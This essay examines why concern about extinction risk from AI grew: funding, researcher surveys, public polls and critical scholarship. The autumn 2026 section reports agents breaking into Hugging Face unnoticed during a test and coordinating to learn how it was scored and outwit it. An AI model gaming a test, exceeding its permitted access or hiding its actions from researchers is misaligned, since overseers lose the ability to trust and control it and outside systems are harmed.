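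It would also tie many donors to the same risk. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude and thought the true figure was probably higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have a lot of money in AI. If so, the field has fewer independent sources of money than the number of funders suggests.

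Another person Chen consulted wondered whether this would matter, because money for AI safety may be worth much less if AI companies have crashed. That would be true if they crashed because progress had stalled, but after a serious accident or a government takeover, the work could be more urgent than ever just as the money ran out.

### Did money come before staff?

In the early years, the money seems to have come before the organisations. Spending rose from about $9 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2019, and the surge in new technical organisations began in 2021. The FTX Future Fund may have added to the surge in 2022, but it did not exist when the surge began. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) that he struggled to find applications worth supporting.

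By 2024 this had reversed, and Mowshowitz found plenty of worthy applicants. He found even more in 2025, and many of them were growing too large for the fund to support. Founders kept starting organisations through 2023 and 2024, even though total giving rose by only about $13 million a year on average, according to McAleese's figures.

Funding is again growing faster than staff. Coefficient Giving doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025, while McAleese's counts suggest that the number of staff had been growing by between 16% and 40% a year. Founders started only five technical organisations in the first nine months of 2025. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. On a smaller scale, FAR.AI also raised money before expanding, securing $30 million and then planning to grow from 15 researchers to more than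 30.

The grants of the late 2010s may have contributed a good deal to the boom in foundings from 2021 to 2024, which came before the far larger sums of 2026. The new money is a better test of whether a lack of funding was holding founders back. If it was, there should be many more organisations by 2027 or 2028. If the field is short of capable people, salaries and computing budgets will rise instead. Coefficient Giving is already encouraging its grantees to spend more on both, so grant totals will probably grow faster than staff numbers.

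Donations can't explain all of the staff growth, because more than a fifth of the people in McAleese's 2025 count worked for three large AI companies or three government bodies, which pay their own staff. The order of events also doesn't prove that the grants caused the foundings, since progress in language models could have motivated both donors and researchers.

### Did donors manufacture the concern?

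Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, thinks the money explains most of the alarm. In Techdirt's *2023*, her review of that year, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine", which had spread calls for a moratorium from the media to politicians. In Techdirt's *2024*, she called it a top-down movement that depended on a few billionaires, mainly Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, took up her research in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to manufacture public distrust of AI.

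Weiss-Blatt's amounts are about right. McAleese's totals for the four main funds come to $431 million up to about 2023, and she describes what her figure leaves out in almost the same words as he does. The grants of 2024 and 2025 bring the sum above $1 billion. However, her claim that Musk provided nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds looks doubtful, given Buterin's gift.

She is also right that donors paid for some of the publicity. She says Open Philanthropy provided over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds, and the center organised a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund and others support a programme that places journalists at outlets such as Bloomberg and the *Guardian* and pays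 their salaries. These payments are a legitimate worry, especially if readers don't know about them. But they don't show what the journalists would have written otherwise, or why hundreds of professors signed the statement.

Defenders reply that the donors were persuaded before they gave money. Karnofsky heard the argument in 2007 and rejected it for years. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were working on the problem long before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. Berger says he was also sceptical when he joined, and he told Smith that the organisation became interested in AI safety when other people found it "really weird". Donors have a reason to describe themselves as far-sighted, but the transcripts of Open Philanthropy's early conversations with MIRI support this order of events.

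Weiss-Blatt's own evidence also suggests that effective altruism's leaders cared about existential risk several years before the donors arrived, so the donors can't have invented the concern. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she uses old forum posts to argue that the leaders cared most about extinction from the start and used global poverty to attract recruits. In 2011 a prominent member of Giving What We Can told a high-school student that a careers group was right to talk about "lives saved" in public and let committed members hear about existential risk. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote in 2012 that for anyone who took the arguments seriously, existential risk dwarfed global poverty.

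The posts are better evidence that some recruits joined to fight malaria without knowing what the leaders thought most important than that the founders planned to mislead people from day one, as Weiss-Blatt concludes. Several posts recommend keeping quiet about AI, but different people wrote them over many years, and some posts criticise the practice. A 2019 guide for members even advised mentioning a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel tricked.

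Defenders also point out that every field of research needs money. McAleese says the US federal government pays for about 40% of the country's basic research, and few people think this discredits the results. But public research agencies generally ask outside experts to review proposals, and a scientist turned down by one agency can often apply to another. AI safety researchers have had one main funder, whose staff can now approve large grants within days. Campos and Schiff think the funder's money let it spread its own strategy and ideology throughout the field. Such influence can distort a field's priorities even if its basic concern is sound.

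Donors amplified an existing concern rather than manufacturing one. They paid people to work on it full time and helped them reach journalists and politicians. Without donors the field would surely be much smaller, but some people would still work in it. Most recent AI safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences have no identifiable link to the field's known organisations or funders. If donors had created the concern, we would expect it to be rare among researchers and members of the public they never paid.

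## Surveys of researchers and the public

AI researchers are the best group to survey for concern that donors didn't pay for, because they understand the technology and most of them don't work for the organisations that warn about it. Public opinion matters because politicians answer to voters and can easily drop a concern that voters rank low.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a small forecasting project led by Katja Grace that won one of the 2015 grants, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It invites people who have published at leading conferences and in leading journals, and has kept its questions almost identical. Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the second survey was as similar to the first as practical. The respondent numbers below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates in the last column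 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round.

| Survey | Respondents | Publication venues covered | Median chance of extinction or something comparable | Even chance that machines beat people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | at least 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 5% | 2047 |
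| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 median comes from a question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example. The 2023 and 2024 medians come from a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Both questions had a median of 5% in 2023, so the difference in wording probably matters little here.

Open Philanthropy alone had given more than $300 million to AI safety by 2023, but the researchers' median estimate of the risk was the same that year as in 2016. Most of that money came too late to explain the concern researchers already had in 2016. But the unchanged median is also hard to reconcile with the evidence explanation, under which well-informed people should become more worried as the systems improve. Researchers did notice the improvement, and between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, they brought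 forward their forecast for machines that beat people at every task by 12 years. They seem to have concluded that such machines would arrive sooner, but not that they would be more dangerous.

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, during a wave of public alarm that began after the researchers had responded. It invited 19,874 researchers, of whom about 10% replied, and analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the question about extinction or loss of power, the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When Portfolio combines all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%.

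The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2%. If roughly half the sample answered this version, as in 2023, and their answers were as spread out as they were then, chance alone could almost have produced a difference of that size.

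The answers vary widely. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares chatbots' estimates with researchers', the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the December 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything. The spread at least means nobody should quote the median as the view of "the experts".

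Many researchers who worry about AI are also optimistic about it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68.3% of researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and that almost half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. In 2024 AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. A much larger share, 72%, favoured more safety research.

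### Who replied, and how much thought they gave it

Nine out of ten researchers invited to the 2024 survey did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar criticism of the 2023 survey. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how large the bias could be and gave the example of worried researchers being three times as likely to reply. If that were true of the 2024 survey, the share giving at least a 10% chance would be about 26% rather than 51%, which would still mean that a quarter of the profession thinks the danger substantial. Among 100 researchers, 26 replying at three times the rate of the other 74 would send about 51% of the replies.

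The real bias is probably smaller. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the project paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered a question finished the survey. She also found the same 5% median among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about a tenth of all respondents had a particular interest in the subject, so enthusiasts alone can't have produced the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher median, around 50%, from a self-selected audience at a Harvard event before anyone had spoken.

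Grace's best check also shows a weakness, because people who have hardly thought about a question have little basis for an answer, and some may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". The respondents' other forecasts depend heavily on wording. In 2024, they expected an even chance of machines beating people at every task by 2042, but of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it's hard to see how both dates could be right.

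AI Impacts makes the fairly modest claim that its numbers disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. That seems right, and the worry isn't limited to places where effective altruists recruited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median answer than the rest and were less likely to reply, which would make the survey understate concern slightly. However, the survey may miss the best-informed people, because staff at the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names.

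Only one poll of working researchers might show whether the events of 2026 changed their minds. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers by the technology site Cybernews in early October, in which nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, apparently from the same poll. The share who wanted to slow down is close to the 34% in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Because the poll had so few respondents and asked a different question, this is at most a hint that researchers' opinions changed less than the headlines did.

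### Main worries and probabilities

A team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Karanam concluded that researchers' worries were much more immediate than the headlines suggested.

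This result need not contradict AI Impacts' 10%. A homeowner may insure her house against fire because she thinks there is a small chance it will burn down, but if asked what worries her most about the house, she'll probably mention the damp. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, which is seldom a disaster that may never happen. Asking for a probability makes them consider a danger they might not have brought up, but doesn't measure how often they think about it.

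In 2024, 83% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Karanam's category is also narrow. Another 4.0% of researchers named alignment and control, meaning keeping AI in line with human values and under human direction, and 1.0% named people's loss of agency or purpose. Including both groups would bring the total to at most 8.4%. Some of those who feared malicious use may have been thinking of engineered viruses, though Karanam found that few gave details. The UCL survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which was defending its own survey at the time.

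The low figure still matters for whether the concern will last. A researcher who thinks extinction is possible but worries mostly about misinformation is unlikely to change jobs over extinction risk, or to object if her university closes an institute that studies it.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 replies. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want it studied.

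About a tenth of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme Field was affiliated with. They were the most worried group, but academics also supported the first statement, rating it 3.95 out of 5 on average. Respondents also divided into those who saw AI as a tool that we can always switch off and those who expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own.

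The respondents least worried about catastrophe tended to know the least about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% knew nothing about "instrumental convergence" beyond perhaps the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Field suggests that safety researchers should explain their basic ideas better. That may help, but the correlation could equally arise because people who already worry about AI read more about it.

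### Letters and a resignation

An anonymous survey takes about 15 minutes to fill in and doesn't commit respondents to anything. Signing a public statement is better evidence of conviction because colleagues and employers can see the signature.

The best-known example is a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. The statement was so effective partly because it was short enough for people who agreed on little else to sign. But it did not commit them to any action, and the executives who signed it went on building more powerful systems.

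More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. This probably took more courage, since the pace of development is their employers' main business. Still, the signatories were a minority. Olson had estimated a few months earlier that just four AI companies had more than 11,000 employees, so even if all the signatories worked at those four, they were only about a tenth of the staff. The others may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never seen the letter. An open letter can't show which, because it doesn't survey a sample.

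Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. In a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. His estimate is much more alarming than AI Impacts' median of 10%, which had no time limit and included outcomes that people would survive. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

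A sincere forecast can still be wrong. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable or they resemble religious arguments. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that humanity won't survive is hard to falsify, because he thinks survival is the more likely outcome.

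It would be strange for an employee to advertise AI companies by resigning and telling the public that two of them can't be trusted. The timing of the warnings does fit the company-interest explanation, since they came within days of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that companies trying to spread such fears would not discourage their staff from talking about them, and he says that Anthropic in particular does discourage it. He has been warning about AI for years and is not neutral, but the resignation supports his argument.

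### Public agreement before 2026

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, and 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 63% expected people to lose control of AI. A 2024 survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of these dangers, also found more than half of Americans concerned.

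People can tell a pollster they are worried about AI without having to give anything up. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles describes readers who see a warning about extinction and, within the hour, ask a chatbot to summarise a document. This is not irrational, since one person giving up chatbots would make no difference to the danger.

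Survey questions are more informative when they mention a downside. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 65% of Americans said that American companies should slow down even if China did not agree to do the same. The group wants stricter policy and chose its own wording, so its numbers probably overstate support. In September 2026, a poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

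The concern extends beyond the United States. KP.ru's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports an online poll of 1,800 Russian adults in early November 2026, in which 59% thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified and 31% thought them exaggerated. The share who thought them justified rose steadily with age, from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60. That pattern is difficult to connect with effective altruism, which recruited mainly among students.

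### The jump in autumn 2026

According to a *Bloomberg* article published in Greek by Insider.gr, people who warned of catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, as attention shifted to AI's economic promise and risks. Then, in late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test without its researchers knowing. Other companies soon admitted to similar incidents. In August, investigators reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* explains that they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored and then outwit it. Coxon resigned about two weeks later.

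The Democratic pollster David Shor tracks how important American voters consider different issues. According to his figures, which thezvi reproduces, AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year. Even so, AI ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. Shor also found that 64% thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action even after being reminded of competition with China.

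The gap between YouGov's 53% and Shor's 64% a year later doesn't show that fear grew by 11 points, because the questions differed. YouGov asked whether AI would destroy humanity, while Shor asked whether it could threaten humanity's survival, which is easier to agree with. The change in importance is better evidence because Shor was updating his own chart. By that measure, the main change in autumn 2026 was that people began to care more about a danger most of them already agreed existed.

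These voters may not have been thinking of extinction, though. Shor's ranking covers AI as a whole, and 80% of voters expected it to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers. Voters who rank AI highly because they fear for their jobs may lose interest in it if unemployment stays low, regardless of the risk of catastrophe.

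The intrusion showed that agents could act together in ways their makers neither intended nor noticed. If the public had responded only to this evidence, and not to drama, salience should have risen most in late July and August. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that concern did grow after the intrusion, but that Coxon's resignation was the tipping point. Coxon's post contained an insider's judgement and no new technical results. However, many voters can't assess a report on agents' behaviour, and it's reasonable for them to pay attention when someone who can assess it gives up his job.

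Politicians reacted quickly. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he arrived for a meeting with one member of Congress after the resignation, about six came through the room, asking questions such as how much time was left. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, where one senator asked whether to make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves.

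It is unclear whether voters still rank AI as highly. News coverage of AI continued into November, when the Democrats won the midterm elections and shares in AI companies fell sharply. But news coverage and share prices are poor measures of how voters rank issues, and an election campaign draws attention to many issues for a few weeks. Two months is also far too short to test whether the rise in AI's importance to voters will last.

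### Where the public is in Downs's cycle

The years before 2026 look like Downs's first stage, in which experts are alarmed and the public isn't. The main difference is that much of the public agreed with the experts whenever polled. Downs was describing attention, so a poll that measures only agreement would not have shown the start of his second stage.

The autumn fits his "alarmed discovery" well, since a dramatic series of events made people suddenly aware of a problem that specialists had discussed for years. The "euphoric enthusiasm" is harder to find. Voters want the government to act, but they may not expect it to solve the problem quickly, and some of the researchers who frightened them say openly that they don't know how to solve it.

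Signs of the third stage, when people discover what a solution would cost, appeared very early. On the Thursday after the midterms, the Nasdaq index fell by 5.5% and the chipmaker AMD by 17.3%. NDTV attributed the losses to fears that a Democratic Congress would slow the industry down. Millions of Americans own shares through their pensions, and most chatbot users like the tools, much as the drivers in Downs's smog example liked their cars. The falls are also evidence against the idea that companies profit from the alarm, at least once voters start to act on it.

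The cycle may instead have begun with ChatGPT and the extinction statement in 2023. In that case, the two years in which the warnings lost ground were the decline, and autumn 2026 was one of the occasional revivals that Downs expected in the final stage. The AI safety institutes that the British and American governments set up in 2023 support this reading, since both outlasted the decline in attention, though under new names. But a revival would normally be weaker than the original peak, and this one looks stronger in Shor's chart. That suggests Downs's model fits poorly when a problem keeps producing new incidents.

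## Interviews, fieldwork and critical readings of the field

Surveys can count the researchers who fear extinction from AI, but interviews, fieldwork and close reading of the field's texts are better suited to studying how they came to fear it and whom they trusted. Much of this research is critical of the field, and some of its authors had taken a side in the dispute long before writing.

### How ideas and recruits spread

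The most detailed study is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. They define an epistemic community as one with clear shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its epistemic culture is, roughly, the practices by which its members come to treat a claim as known. Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one such community, whose moral convictions have fused with its claims about AI.

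They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and decides to work on risks from AI. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Eventually she notices that the people who shaped her career are also shaping how companies, universities, journalists and governments think about AI.

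One of four mechanisms that keep the field insular is careers advice combined with web forums, above all LessWrong, where many alignment researchers post their work. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, LessWrong's more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits people who have won "significant trust" from existing members. Good posts on LessWrong can earn that trust, but a job in AI alignment isn't enough, so newcomers have a reason to learn the community's style before they join.

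Forecasting also spreads the community's ideas. Members publish dates and probabilities for advanced AI, which people can then repeat without the reasoning behind them. Research papers spread ideas too, and some appear on the forums before anywhere else. Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the community cares about. They can attract outsiders, but the organisers choose the question and the judges.

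Ahmed and colleagues think the FTX Future Fund's money helped bring ideas about existential risk into the mainstream in 2022. They also found that the community was still thriving after the fund collapsed, which suggests that it depended on more than that one donor.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study by Ahmed and colleagues an ethnography, which usually implies long, close observation of a group. Ahmed and colleagues describe it more modestly as an analysis of four "core sites". *Epistemic Norms* also draws on the study to warn of monoculture, because members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and mistakes can go unchallenged in a close network with its own jargon. It proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to document their work so that outsiders could check it.

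All four mechanisms exist in other fields too; physicists, for example, also have careers advice, preprints and prizes. Testing whether the culture produced the concern would require comparing this community with one that recruited in the same way and failed, but Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only this one. They may also have described the field's core better than its edges, since most recent conference papers on AI safety have no identifiable link to that core.

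Recruiters can change minds quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people at Harvard before and after a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligent AI. Afterwards, their median estimate was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

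That could mean that newcomers are easy to persuade, or that they had more to learn. Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey report. The result can't show whether the new opinions lasted, or whether an equally good talk by a sceptic would have moved the same people the other way.

### Who counts as an expert

The sociologist Vassilis Galanos has studied how people acquired the authority to speak about AI risk. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) followed public warnings between 2014 and 2018 from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Many came from "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who made claims about another. Galanos found AI specialists largely absent from these debates and recommended that governments consult them.

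Galanos argues in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* that famous figures such as Hawking and Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming. This would explain how a claim could gain authority without new evidence. But they had support from within the field even in 2014, when Russell, an AI professor, wrote the *Huffington Post* article with Hawking. Leading AI researchers signed the open letter a few months later.

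The argument became harder to make once Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, began to warn of extinction himself. Galanos treats Hinton's role as part of a larger change, in which "AI" came to mean neural networks. Specialists in the older tradition of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, had tended to dismiss neural networks as advanced statistics. They also remembered the "AI winters", when funding dried up after earlier excitement, and were wary of talk about existential risk. The sceptics' opinions therefore have a social history too, and a sociological account needs to explain them as well as those of the worried researchers.

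In another talk, *AI hype and experts* (2019), Galanos called the data behind Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suspicious as evidence of expertise. A deeper problem is that nobody knows what the relevant expertise would be. Someone who can train a neural network may have no special insight into whether people could control a much more capable one. Knowing the field doesn't guarantee caution either. Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days, partly because its core theoretical assumptions are so vague.

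Long interviews can show how specialists reason about existential risk. For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, Galanos interviewed 25 specialists based in Britain and compared their views with documents from two earlier periods of excitement about AI, 1960–1975 and 1980–1990. Field transcribed 42 interviews in which another researcher, Gates, presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought.

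Samples this small can show the range of opinions but not how common each one is. Gates's interviewees had also just heard the case for worrying, so their answers show how experts respond to the argument, not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

### One moral outlook

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) focus more on what the field believes than on how it recruits. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated existential risk studies since Bostrom's first papers. This approach combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence). It holds that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure.

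Cremer and Kemp trace the outlook's influence to the definition of existential risk. In his later work, Bostrom includes in that definition any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that we could feasibly achieve. By that standard, a nuclear war that kills everyone belongs in the same category as a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without much new technology.

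Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians must be rarer still. Transhumanists are an even narrower group. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a survey in 2007, 90% were men.

Ord tries to avoid this objection by defining an existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, without specifying what that potential is. He suggests that we first make ourselves safe and then take as long as we need to decide what future we want. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't recognise a threat to our potential until we know what that potential is. A permanent return to life without agriculture would destroy humanity's potential for a transhumanist, but perhaps not for someone who cares most about virtue or equality.

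Cremer and Kemp also think that the approach distorts priorities. Someone looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone will prefer a danger with a complete account of how that would happen to one with good data, and so will put AI before climate change. Someone who thinks humanity needs advanced technology will prefer research on safe AI to a ban. Cremer and Kemp find this second preference in *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk, which recommends research on aligned AI over delaying or stopping AI development.

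The record only partly supports these criticisms. Donors have given far more to AI safety than to work on most other catastrophes, but AI's share of the academic literature on catastrophic risk is only slightly larger than climate change's. Cremer and Kemp count Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* among the approach's best-known texts, yet in 2023 his Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. People who share much of the outlook can evidently disagree about whether to slow AI development.

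Cremer and Kemp accept that almost any moral theory condemns extinction. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. The techno-utopian outlook is therefore not needed to explain why people would want to prevent extinction, but it helps explain why a small group thought the problem more important than malaria long before there was much evidence.

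Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of how likely catastrophes are from the ethics of extinction and from the question of what kind of society we should want. A researcher could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without taking a position on posthumans. They also want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking, because the field's main centres are at a few elite universities and in the San Francisco Bay Area, and rich donors often advise the field as well as fund it.

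### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, who co-wrote the history of the field's three waves, make a more sweeping accusation. In a 2024 paper, they argue that a bundle of ideologies, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL, motivates much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across a very wide range of tasks. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists the ideologies as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism.

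Cremer and Kemp call the field's outlook unrepresentative, and Gebru and Torres trace it to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres think that many of the same attitudes, including racism and ableism, persist among people who build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while companies use words such as "safety" to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Jaiswal (2025), summarising their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, stresses their objection that AGI's applications are undefined, so engineers cannot test it against its purpose as they would a bridge or a braking system.

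The paper's claims about the movements' ancestry and their present behaviour need different evidence. Letters, citations and shared membership could show that today's movements descend from older ones. We would need evidence about current practice to show that an engineer now working on AI safety shares the older movements' prejudices, or that her employer uses her work to avoid regulation.

Worry about machines is also older than effective altruism, longtermism and every AI company. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine" was approaching as machines became more efficient.

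Treating the seven movements as a bundle hides a disagreement about whether to build AGI. Some of the people covered by the acronym are building it as fast as they can, while others campaign to stop them. Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI, which puts them close to Soares on policy, though for different reasons. The theory explains why some technologists find AGI attractive better than it explains why others fear it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper as an answer to how AGI became such a dominant goal.

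### Speculation in academic journals

In *AI going rogue?*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) critically examined the arguments in academic papers on AI and existential risk. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of scholarly work, on 27 September 2024 and found 233 papers. They removed 45 duplicates, cut the remaining 188 to 110 after reading the abstracts, and dropped another 29 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the final 81.

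They looked at how the papers defined AI, how they estimated the timing and probability of disaster, and what they assumed about the surrounding world. Many papers compared machines with people and inferred general ability from success at games or benchmarks. A considerable share defined dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or similar inner states, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. The most striking gap was that almost no paper discussed the chips, data centres, investment or politics on which future AI would depend.

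Numerical estimates were very common. One paper suggested that one kind of AI system could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%, and another proposed 5% as a minimum acceptable level of risk. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make speculation look precise and make the people who produce them look like experts. Ahmed and colleagues' analysis of forecasting suggests how the figures could then spread.

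The reviewers mention a few exceptions, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity make explosive growth in machine intelligence unlikely. The reviewers conclude that existential risks from AI are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Weak arguments for a danger do not show that the danger is small. The sample also leaves out much of the field's best work, because it contains only English-language papers from two databases that exclude forum posts and preprints. The reviewers admit that the databases miss some views, but they mean critical scholarship. Their search also predates the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents that broke in didn't need to be conscious, so defining dangerous AI by consciousness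 now looks even less useful than the reviewers thought.

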